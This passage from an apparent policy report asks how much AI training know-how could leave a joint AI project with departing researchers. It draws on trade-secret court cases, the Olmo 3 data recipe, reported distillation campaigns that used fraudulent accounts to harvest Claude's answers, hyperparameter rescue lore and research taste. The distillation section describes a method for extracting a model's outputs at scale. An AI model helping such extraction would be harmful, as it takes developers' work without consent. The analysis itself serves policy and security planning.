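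A jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found insufficient evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

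Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese organisations on the sanctions list.

A joint project could expect less from the courts. Ding copied files while living in the United States, where prosecutors could arrest him. If a government withdrew from the project and called its researchers home, the other members' courts could not reach them, and that government might have asked them to bring files. It would also know the withdrawal date before the other members did, so its staff could copy files for months beforehand, as Ding did for a year. Closing their accounts on the day of withdrawal would then be too late. The project would need to monitor copying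 by staff of every nationality from the start.

### xAI and the engineer who left for OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers to work on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, before he took a job at OpenAI in August 2025. According to the CCN article *Elon Musk*, xAI sued him that month, alleging that he had copied trade secrets from his company laptop to personal storage three days before he resigned. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had the secrets. The suit against Li does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

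In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that she found even the revised complaint did not make a plausible case that OpenAI had knowingly received or used secrets from former xAI employees. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* (Asan, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Lin also criticised xAI for treating questions about a recruit's past experience as requests for trade secrets.

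That criticism reflects a limit on what a former employer can prove. When someone copies a file, the employer's systems usually record the account, the time and the destination. When an engineer tells her new colleagues that a certain approach isn't worth trying, there may be no record, and the colleagues might have reached the same conclusion on their own. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, published by the law firm Fenwick, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk recommend that AI companies check security logs when people leave, recover their devices and have them sign sworn statements. These steps mostly catch or deter people who take files. The main exception is their advice to give employees access only to what their work requires, because it also limits what people can remember.

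Court cases mostly involve people who copied files and left evidence, so they can't show how much know-how leaves AI companies or how much of it people remember rather than copy. An engineer who copied nothing and rebuilt a pipeline from memory might have transferred as much as Ding did, and nobody would have had grounds to sue.

Courts do sometimes restrict what people do with their memories, but they seem to need evidence of copying first. CCN reports that in Waymo's dispute with Uber over lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use, the court barred Uber from letting a former Waymo engineer direct its lidar work, even though he claimed to have deleted the files at issue. If a state withdrew from a joint project, the remaining members could enforce such an order against a researcher who had returned there only if that state's courts agreed.

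## Data recipes

Training data take up even more storage than weights. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, prepared 36.5 terabytes of web text for its Olmo 3 models. That is more than 36 times the size of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. No engineer could memorize such a collection, but she could remember where the text came from and how her team cleaned it, and use that knowledge to build another.

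### Data, recipe and practice tasks

The data are the text, code and images, which a project keeps as files. The recipe is the set of decisions that produced them, including how much synthetic data (text that a model or program has written or rewritten) to add. Most of these decisions fit in a short sentence or a single number.

Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are partly recipe and partly data. A model attempts a problem, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that reads the answer. A researcher can easily remember that her project used programming problems with hidden tests and how it turned test results into scores, but she can't remember 20,000 problems and the tests for each.

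### One open recipe, step by step

Leading laboratories publish little about their data recipes, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. Their institute released the data and code along with the models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules removed 84.6% of them, dropping pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. An engineer who had worked on this step could list the rules from memory, though she might get some of the cut-offs wrong.

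Next the team removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest. The team also cut repeated passages within pages, such as headers and footers, and ended up with 9.7 billion documents. The idea is easy to remember, but comparing billions of documents efficiently is hard, and the team wrote its own software to do it.

A small program then sorted the documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. The second program was trained on good examples from collections of questions and answers, explanations and chatbot conversations, and bad examples from ordinary web pages. The team divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which gave it 480 groups that it could use in different amounts.

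The researchers chose the mixture of training text by training many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture. They fitted formulas that predicted test scores from the mixture, and used these to find a better mixture. It contained far more science and software text than the web does. They also repeated the best text. For one topic, they discarded the worst 40% and used the best 5% seven times.

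Their rule of thumb was five tiny models per category, or about 120 for the 24 topics. Multiplying a model's weights by its training tokens gives a rough measure of training compute. By that measure, 120 of these runs would use less than 0.01% of the compute needed to pretrain the large model. A departing team that had forgotten the mixture could therefore find a new one with little compute if it remembered the method.

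The final pretraining mix had 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. The PDFs took disproportionate effort to obtain. The institute's own crawler collected 238 million of them, and a model converted the pages to text. Human annotators helped the team decide which kinds of document containing personal information were meant for the public. After all the filters, 108 million PDFs remained.

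After pretraining, the researchers trained the model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens from 24 sources. More than 57% of these tokens came from sources they label synthetic. To test a source, they continued training a model on five billion of its tokens mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with that of training on ten billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 test runs and kept five.

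Post-training started with about 2.25 million worked answers, most written by other models. It then used pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts. About 30,000 of these prompts were mathematics problems, which a program graded by comparing the model's answer with a reference. Another 30,000 gave precise instructions, and a program checked whether the model met each requirement. The coding tasks came with tests, many written by models, and the team kept a problem only if a sample solution passed more than 80% of its tests. For general conversation, a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1.

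To get tasks of the right difficulty, the team also had its smaller model try each one eight times and removed those the model solved more than five times. That rule is easy to remember, but a list of suitable tasks becomes outdated as models improve.

| Part of the recipe | What fits on a page | What takes large files or much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | The order of the filters, the topics, the rule for repeating good text | 252.6 billion documents to clean, and software that finds near-copies |
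| Academic PDFs | The kinds of site to crawl and of document to drop | 238 million files to download and convert |
| Later training mix | 24 sources and their shares | Generating the synthetic text and running the tests |
| Practice tasks | Four kinds of task and a way to grade each | About 105,000 prompts, many with reference answers or tests |

### Rebuilding a dataset from its recipe

The Olmo team also faced a small version of a departing team's problem when it wanted to use several public datasets that other groups had made by having Meta's Llama models rewrite text. Llama's licence added restrictions, so the team made its own versions, usually with the same kind of source text and the same method but a different model, Qwen3.

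The team's copy of SwallowMath, a mathematics dataset, worked slightly better than the original. Further training on the copy raised a model's score on a standard mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16 for the original. The team's copy of a second mathematics dataset worked about as well as the original. Its copy of a programming dataset did worse. With five billion tokens, the copy raised the score on a coding test by 5 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and it beat the original only when the team used 12.5 billion tokens.

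These results suggest that a good recipe can replace the files, though this takes some computing. But the Olmo team could read the published methods, including the exact prompt behind SwallowMath. Someone leaving a joint project would remember that the project rewrote mathematical web pages as clean worked solutions. Without the exact prompt, they might need several attempts to write one as good.

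### What better data are worth

Researchers measure the value of a recipe by training the same model several times and changing only the data. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) made this a standard test by having everyone filter the same pool of web pages and fixing the training and evaluation procedures so that results were comparable. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) instead uses a common procedure to compare finished datasets that different groups have released.

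*Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) compares four models that differ only in the text they were trained on. Each has three billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The best model, whose training text was filtered by a method an AI system designed, averaged 44.13 across 18 tests, 1.71 points above the model trained on DCLM's collection. If such systems keep improving, a team leaving the project could use one to search for good filters instead of relying on what its members remember.

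Bigger changes in the data have much bigger effects. The Olmo team tried three versions of its 100-billion-token stage. A mix without mathematics, code or reasoning examples scored 27.5 on mathematics, while the final mix scored 57.3. A mix that favoured those subjects reached 60.8, but its score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. By comparison, five rounds of refining candidate mixes raised the average score across all subjects from 49.7 to 53.1. On this evidence, a team that remembered the main choices would recover most of the benefit and lose the few points gained from refinement. The models were small, though, and a few points may matter more to a project competing at the frontier.

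*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that read images as well as text. Among models with the same design and computing budget, better pretraining data alone produced large gains. The paper also reports using up to about 150 times less training compute than models that had undergone extensive post-training. Those models were built differently, so the savings can't all be credited to the data.

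Occasionally one small rule about training data has a large effect. The Olmo team found that if its later training text contained the special markers that separate chat turns, the model began producing them itself. Its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49.43 to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Someone who remembered this could tell new colleagues in one sentence and save them days of confusion.

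### Suppliers who know the recipe

Some of the knowledge is outside the project from the start. Laboratories pay experts to write and grade answers, and they buy practice tasks. Suppose a supplier has built 5,000 tasks in which a model must repair faulty accounting software. The supplier's staff know what the project thought its model was bad at, how difficult the tasks had to be and which ones the project rejected. A contract could stop the supplier from selling the same tasks again, but its staff would still know how to make similar ones, and a state that left the project could hire them.

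Other companies, such as Datology, sell data selection itself. Datology's name appears on three of the 14 models in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). To test whether well-chosen data can make answers more concise, the experiment compares pairs of models at three sizes, changing only the pretraining data within each pair. A project that hired such a company would rely on filtering methods it might never fully see, so its researchers could not take those methods home, though their government could hire the company too.

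Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add checks on suppliers at the third of their five security levels, and at the highest levels they would also divide information among suppliers. Dividing orders would limit what any one supplier learned, but would make it harder for suppliers to notice when the project was buying the wrong thing.

Public datasets are another source of know-how that the project cannot control. Many of the practice prompts in Olmo 3 came from collections that other groups had published, and a departing team could download the same collections immediately.

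### Learning from a released model's answers

People outside the project can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The Olmo team used answers from models made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others.

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about seven times as many as the worked answers that Olmo 3 used. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior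 Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said DeepSeek collected Claude's answers and also had Claude score answers against set criteria, which turned it into a grader for reinforcement learning. It added that such campaigns can also use a model to generate tens of thousands of new practice tasks. If this is right, outsiders can use a released model to produce much of what they would otherwise need experts to write.

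OpenAI made similar complaints to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls did not cover this kind of copying. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

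The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports. By September, China was promising countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement also defended US chip export controls on China, which the company already supported.

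Critics also question whether American companies are in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) discussed the February allegations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records. Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much better the Chinese models became. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI industry as a whole. Billions of tokens are plenty for post-training but far fewer than the trillions that pretraining takes.

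Copying answers also has limits. After Olmo 3 had trained on 2.25 million worked answers, further training on answers from a strong Qwen model made it worse. The team could still use those answers by pairing each with a poor one from a much smaller Qwen model and training Olmo to prefer the better one. This method is simple enough to remember, and knowing it could help a returning team get more out of copied answers.

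A joint project that sold access to its model would face the same risk from a former member. The project could close known accounts, but some companies reportedly buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. Returning researchers would also know which subjects the model was best at, and so which of its answers to collect.

### What the 40 could write down in a week

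Suppose ten of the 40 researchers who leave had worked on data, and they spend their first week home writing down what they remember. They could list the sources, the order of the filters and the rough share of each kind of text. They could also describe which synthetic data the project made, which model wrote it and how the graders scored each kind of task. Their notes would probably include the sources the project tried and dropped, though people remember failed experiments unevenly.

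Many of their figures would be approximate, but this would do limited harm because the best mixture depends on the text available, so the team would have to work out its own shares anyway. The Olmo researchers found that the topic shares they had chosen for pretraining gave no improvement in the next stage, and went back to the natural shares. They also developed their recipe on models with seven billion weights or fewer before applying it to their larger model, so a team could start testing its notes before its government had a large data centre.

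The web text would be the easiest part to replace. The snapshots are public, and the Allen Institute has released more than nine trillion tokens of cleaned text. The team could start with that and apply the filters it remembered from the joint project.

The team would have no copies of the answers the project had bought from experts, the project's practice tasks and tests, the archives publishers had licensed to it, or its users' conversations, and replacing them would take money and time. The team could generate some substitutes with other models, but it would have to hire experts for tasks on which those models were weak. A government planning to withdraw could shorten the wait by ordering from the project's suppliers months before it told its partners.

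## Hyperparameter lore and the memory of failed experiments

A team that has rebuilt its training data still has to choose the settings for the run. The final list of settings fits on a page, and many laboratories publish theirs. Learning to choose settings for a bigger model and to handle a run that goes wrong takes much longer, because people learn both mainly from expensive runs.

### The settings of one large run

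OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, is a well-documented example. It has 175 billion weights in 96 layers (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Each layer is 12,288 numbers wide and has 96 attention heads, the parts that work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. That makes 128 numbers per head, as in every OPT model with 6.7 billion weights or more.

Initialisation gives the weights random values before training. The OPT team started most weights at a typical size of 0.006 and made some about 14 times smaller, because the contributions of 96 layers add up. The batch size, the number of tokens per update, was two million. The learning rate rose from zero to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 updates, and the team planned to lower it to a tenth of that over 300 billion tokens, or about 150,000 updates.

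The team took most of these settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. Copying is still common. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, lists the peak learning rates of eight published models. All eight lie between 0.0002 and 0.00042, although the models range from three billion weights to a trillion.

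A rough hyperparameter value is often good enough. When Hugging Face trained a model with a billion weights at four learning rates, 0.05 ruined the run almost at once and 0.0001 made the model learn slowly, but 0.0005 and 0.005 gave similar results despite the tenfold difference. An engineer who remembered a setting only approximately would probably lose little, though she would have to be more careful with a long run. For its three-billion-weight SmolLM3 model, Hugging Face found 0.0003 slightly better than 0.0002 in short trials but chose the lower rate because the higher one was more likely to become unstable over a month.

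### From a narrow model to a wide one

Copying settings is harder when nobody has published a model of the same size, because a learning rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) explains why and gives a rule for converting the learning rate, called maximal update parametrization (muP).

In a hidden layer of width n, each unit adds up n incoming numbers, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, the usual method for updating weights, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. These small changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step moves it by an amount proportional to

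n · η

If the layer becomes 16 times wider and η stays the same, each step moves the sum 16 times as far, and the model can overshoot. To keep the movement constant, the team has to reduce the rate as the width grows:

η(large) = η(small) · n(small) / n(large)

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a model with a width of 256, which had only about 40 million weights, and chose a learning rate of 0.006. With the small model as the reference, the rule gives the hidden layers of the large one a rate of

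0.006 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.000375

The layer that turns tokens into numbers keeps the rate of 0.006. It looks up one entry per token, however wide the model is, and would hardly learn at the lower rate. The method also changes the starting size of the output weights and the scaling inside the attention heads, and it works properly only if the team makes all the changes together.

The search took 467 small runs, more than a fifth of which diverged, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover. It used only about 7% as much computing as pretraining the large model once. In a separate test on translation models, carrying the settings over without the rule made training diverge. The 6.7-billion-weight model beat the original GPT-3 model of that size and roughly matched one twice as large. Some of the gain may have come from the new model's different form of attention and more precise arithmetic.

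The rule works poorly for settings that mainly stop a model from memorising its data, and the best initialisation did not carry over well when the researchers made models deeper instead of wider. But the rule is public, and Microsoft released free software for applying it, so a departing team would not need to remember the derivation.

### What short trials miss

A trial differs from the full run in length as well as width. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 processors for about a month, after trying out its design on 100 billion tokens. Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. One cause was the data-loading program, which built an index that grew with the planned number of updates. The index had been harmless in trials planned for tens of thousands of updates but severely slowed a run planned for about three million.

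Methods can also behave differently when the model's size changes. In Hugging Face's trials on a model with one billion weights, Muon and AdEMAMix, two newer alternatives to Adam, reached a lower loss than AdamW, the usual version of Adam. At three billion weights the two newer methods diverged more often, and the team went back to AdamW.

Hugging Face advises that a change that hurts a small model can safely be dropped, but one that helps should be tested again on a model closer to the final size and over more tokens.

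### The value, the reason and the rescue

An engineer who remembers a learning rate of 0.000375 can use it for one model. If she also remembers why the rate falls with width, she can halve it for a model twice as wide. But Yang and colleagues' large run kept diverging even with the converted settings. They traced the failures to the 16-bit number format, which rounded very small values to zero, and finished the run in 32-bit. They could not have noticed the problem, guessed where to look or chosen a remedy from the number and the theory alone.

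Meta's team needed the same skill during the two months it spent training OPT-175B on 992 processors. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The job ran only 52% to 59% of the time, according to the web page *OPT-175B* by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

The loss also diverged repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually recover by restarting from a saved copy of the model at a lower learning rate, but they had to choose the right copy. They noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the scaling factor that keeps small numbers from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic fell towards zero and the last layer's outputs suddenly grew larger. They therefore restarted from points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink.

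That rule is now explicit, and anyone can follow it, but the team had to work it out from its own failures during the run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full logbook along with the models. The forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. A reader can learn which remedies the engineers tried and in what order, but will get little practice in deciding under pressure whether a small rise in the loss is harmless.

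In Hugging Face's account of SmolLM3, the loss curve became noisier after the team replaced a faulty data loader. Someone remembered a bug from a few years earlier, in which the loader had shuffled the documents but not the passages within a batch. The new loader had a similar fault, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour. Someone who had never seen the earlier bug might have blamed the learning rate.

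The other fault came from splitting the model across two processors because it was too large for one processor's memory. By mistake, both halves started from the same random numbers. The loss still fell smoothly, but after a trillion tokens SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than the company's older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team noticed only because it had kept the older model's intermediate results. It found the cause within a day by training a small model with and without the split, then restarted the run. A departing team without files would have no such results to compare with its first run, although it could use those from a public model.

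Software now does part of the rescue work. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run on about 16,000 processors had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, and automation handled 99% of the recoveries. A returning team could write or download tools that replace a broken machine and restart the job. Recognizing a hidden fault in a run that looks healthy is harder to automate, although coding agents may get better at it.

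### What failed experiments are worth

Zhang and colleagues also tried remedies that did not work. They replaced AdamW with a simpler update method, saw progress stall and switched back. Knowing what someone has tried without success is called negative knowledge.

Suppose a project has 20 candidate methods for stabilising a run, only one works, and each needs one large test. A team that has to compare them all runs 20 tests, so knowing the winner saves it 19, with one still needed to check the method on its own machines. If a newcomer can recognise the winner when it tests it and stop there, it needs 10.5 tests on average, and knowing the answer saves 9.5. Someone who has forgotten the winner but remembers ten of the failures needs 5.5 tests on average, which saves five. Knowing what failed saves the most when none of the 20 works, because an uninformed team would run every test and find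 nothing.

SmolLM3's trials give an idea of how much compute this knowledge could save. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials using 115,200 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), an average of at most about 1,150 each. Avoiding 19 average trials would therefore save up to about 22,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of what the main run used. Tests closer to full size would use much more compute, and small trials are least reliable at predicting results at that scale.

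Outsiders have trouble getting this knowledge because laboratories seldom write up what failed. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write the Hugging Face guide, says in the summary of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". A departing team could take its knowledge of these failures home without copying any files.

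A remembered failure can save a team from repeating tests, but it can also be wrong and steer the team away from the best method. The blog post *Lessons from OPT logbook* notes that Meta's team could not get swish, a function that shapes each unit's output, to work well with its mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Many later models, including Meta's own Llama, use a variant of swish. Hugging Face suspects that the splitting bug also caused its trouble with Muon and AdEMAMix, but has not confirmed this. Someone who left before the team found the bug might tell colleagues that Muon doesn't work above a billion weights, although Kimi K2, with a trillion, used a version of it.

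### Knowing that it can be done

Suppose a team with the same 20 candidates thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them works. After 15 failures, the chance that one of the remaining five works has fallen to 20%, so the next test has a 4% chance of succeeding. Many managers would stop there. After the same 15 failures, a team that knows another laboratory has succeeded with one of the 20 would give the next test a 20% chance and would be sure to succeed within five tests.

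This kind of knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar, but lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them larger improved them so predictably. The study draws on nine models and about 30 interviews or email exchanges with experts. Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its imitators. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have made the discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

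A joint project can't keep this secret once it releases a model, and a team that leaves after the release adds little to what everyone can already see. A team that leaves while a success is still private is a greater threat to the project's lead.

### How quickly outsiders caught up

As far as the public record shows, the companies below caught up without hiring a team from the leader. Their cases give an idea of how long a lead might last if nobody left.

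| The leader's model | Who caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind, with a better model called Gopher | 7 months after publication |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Meta, with OPT-175B, about as good and open to approved researchers | 23 months after publication |
| OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek, with R1, an open model that also reasons at length before answering | About 4 months after release |
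| Leading closed models (2026) | Developers of open models | About 4 months, by Epoch AI's estimate |

The figures depend heavily on which dates are used. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but described it publicly only a year later, so outsiders would have counted 19 months. Meta's model barely met Cottier's standard for being equally good, with about 2% lower accuracy on average.

DeepSeek's four months to catch up with o1 are counted from o1's public release. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research, dates OpenAI's early work, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. DeepSeek caught up about 14 months after that date. OpenAI therefore kept the approach to itself for ten months, but its lead lasted only four more after o1 appeared. DeepSeek may have begun before September 2024, so the release may not have caused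 all of the rapid progress that followed.

Buck and Anders also point out that open models probably relied heavily on distillation, so the gap in ability understates how far behind their developers are in algorithms. A company four months behind in test scores might fall further behind if it lost access to the leading model's outputs.

Buck, who drafted the post, guesses that a job at a leading AI company would help him about as much as knowing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. His estimate covers only knowledge that helps make AI safe, and he already talks to many company researchers. He rates algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside information for that purpose. An engineer who wanted to build a competing model would care about different things and would probably gain more from the job.

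The estimate also leaves out skill. It compares what people would know, but an engineer who spent two years in the project would also have learned how to run a large training job. Buck expects the information gap to shrink in the near term because competition pushes companies to release models quickly, but thinks it could grow considerably if one company pulled far ahead and had less reason to publish. A joint project with a comfortable lead might be in that position.

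The catch-up times are weak evidence of how much tacit skill matters, because the companies that caught up quickly already had experienced people. Cottier is 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million, sometimes with a university or state partner. He knew of none that a state laboratory, a university or a very small company had built alone. He found one other group trying to reproduce GPT-3, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded. A state that lacks experienced engineers might therefore need much longer than any time in the table, and a returning team would give it those engineers.

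OpenAI had also published GPT-3's hyperparameters. Cottier estimates that releasing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves an imitator about 8% of its total computing cost, with a range of 1% to 20%, and that EleutherAI saved about a month by using GPT-3's. Leading laboratories publish less now, so a departing team's memory of the hyperparameters might save an imitator more than 8%.

### Experience and computing power

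Cottier found that the largest barrier to matching GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimates that projects spent on average 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. He also tried to estimate how far money could replace skill. With a computing budget of about $2 million, reproducing GPT-3 in 2022 would have required the people and equipment of the three to seven best laboratories in the world, because there was little room for failed runs. With about $10 million, four people with two years of full-time experience between them could have done it, because they could have paid for more failed runs.

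These are rough estimates with wide ranges, for a model now far behind the frontier. But they suggest that hyperparameter lore would matter most to a withdrawing state that had only just enough chips. Such a state would depend on people who knew which trials to skip, while a richer one could partly make up for inexperienced staff by paying for more trials.

Even a team that perfectly remembered every setting and failure would still have to pay for the final run. Hugging Face spent 37% of SmolLM3's GPU-hours on trials and debugging, so a team that skipped all of that would still have needed the other 63%. Developers had less experience to draw on for GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that its final run cost $12 million out of a total of $49 million. A team that had known everything in advance could have avoided up to three quarters of the cost.

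The 40 researchers in the hypothetical withdrawal would probably save the most by rebuilding the same generation of model they had just worked on. They would save less on a larger one, because some of their settings would no longer apply and they would meet failures nobody had seen before. If their government could afford only a tenth of the project's chips, they would do better to train a smaller model, for which they had already seen hundreds of trials.

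## Research taste in people and in AI systems

A team training its largest model yet can't rely only on the settings and failures it remembers. It also needs research taste to decide which untested ideas deserve its computing time.

### Spending 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 GPU-hours to find a cheaper way to train a model. She could spend them all on one large test of a new method for updating the weights, which she thinks has a 30% chance of working. Or she could run five tests of 200 GPU-hours each on small changes to the model's design, each with a 15% chance of working. Any success would cut the cost of training by 10%. A simple way to compare the tests is the expected saving per GPU-hour:

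p · g / c

A test's expected saving per GPU-hour is its chance of success times the saving if it succeeds, divided by the GPU-hours it uses. The large test gives 0.3 × 10% / 1,000, or 0.003% per GPU-hour. Each small test gives 0.15 × 10% / 200, or 0.0075%, so the researcher should run the small ones.

The arithmetic is easy, but the researcher has to estimate the chances herself. If the small changes actually have only a 3% chance of working, they are worth half as much per GPU-hour as the large test. Research taste is largely the ability to get such estimates roughly right, usually without writing them down. It also includes designing a test that uses little compute but is large enough to give a reliable result.

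The formula leaves out what she learns when a test fails. *You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. A failure that rules out a whole family of ideas may be worth more than a small gain, and a success she could have predicted is worth little. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, likewise treats predictable experiments as a poor use of a limited budget.

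People can also choose good experiments for reasons other than taste. If the researcher knows that the new update method failed at her last job, she will skip it, but so could anyone she told. If she writes code twice as fast as her colleagues, she can run more tests without choosing them any better. Intelligence helps, but a brilliant newcomer from mathematics has not seen enough training runs to know which gains on small models usually disappear on large ones. To isolate taste, one would have to give two people the same information, programmer and computing budget, and see whose experiments made more progress.

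### Eight answers from friends

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that few studies have systematically measured taste in people or in AI models. Forecasters have therefore relied on asking researchers. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person.

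Eight people answered, and the median was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attribute a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments. That would leave a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, such as faster coding.

These figures are weak evidence. Eight friends of the forecasters are not a representative sample, and nobody has worked at a company staffed entirely by its best or its median people, so they had to imagine both. They may also have mistaken luck for taste. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, some staff at the big laboratories are known for picking experiments that pay off, but the process is still very hit-and-miss. If 100 researchers with identical taste each chose ten experiments with a 10% chance of success, they would average one success each, but about seven would have three or more by luck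 alone, and their colleagues may well credit them with taste.

The AI Futures Project later built a more elaborate forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which taste is one of the main influences on how fast AI could improve itself. The forecasters say that only some of the model's parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Their later survey on differences in taste had 12 respondents.

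The guesses still show why a project might worry about losing its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that a company with a tenth of its computing power would do research at about 40% of its usual speed. They lowered this figure from the 60% median in a poll of six AI safety researchers. If both estimates were right, a team of only the best choosers with a tenth of the chips would work 0.4 × 3.25 = 1.3 times as fast as a median team with all of them.

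A withdrawing state is unlikely to get such a team. The 40 leavers in the hypothetical project held ordinary posts, so on average they would probably choose experiments about as well as the 360 who stayed. The project would lose more if one of the leavers had been choosing experiments for a whole group, because her choices would have affected the results of everyone in it.

### Experts and models with the same budget

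*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to the controlled comparison described above, using AI models and human experts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run the code. A second AI system, the same in every trial, runs the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 processor. A trial ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

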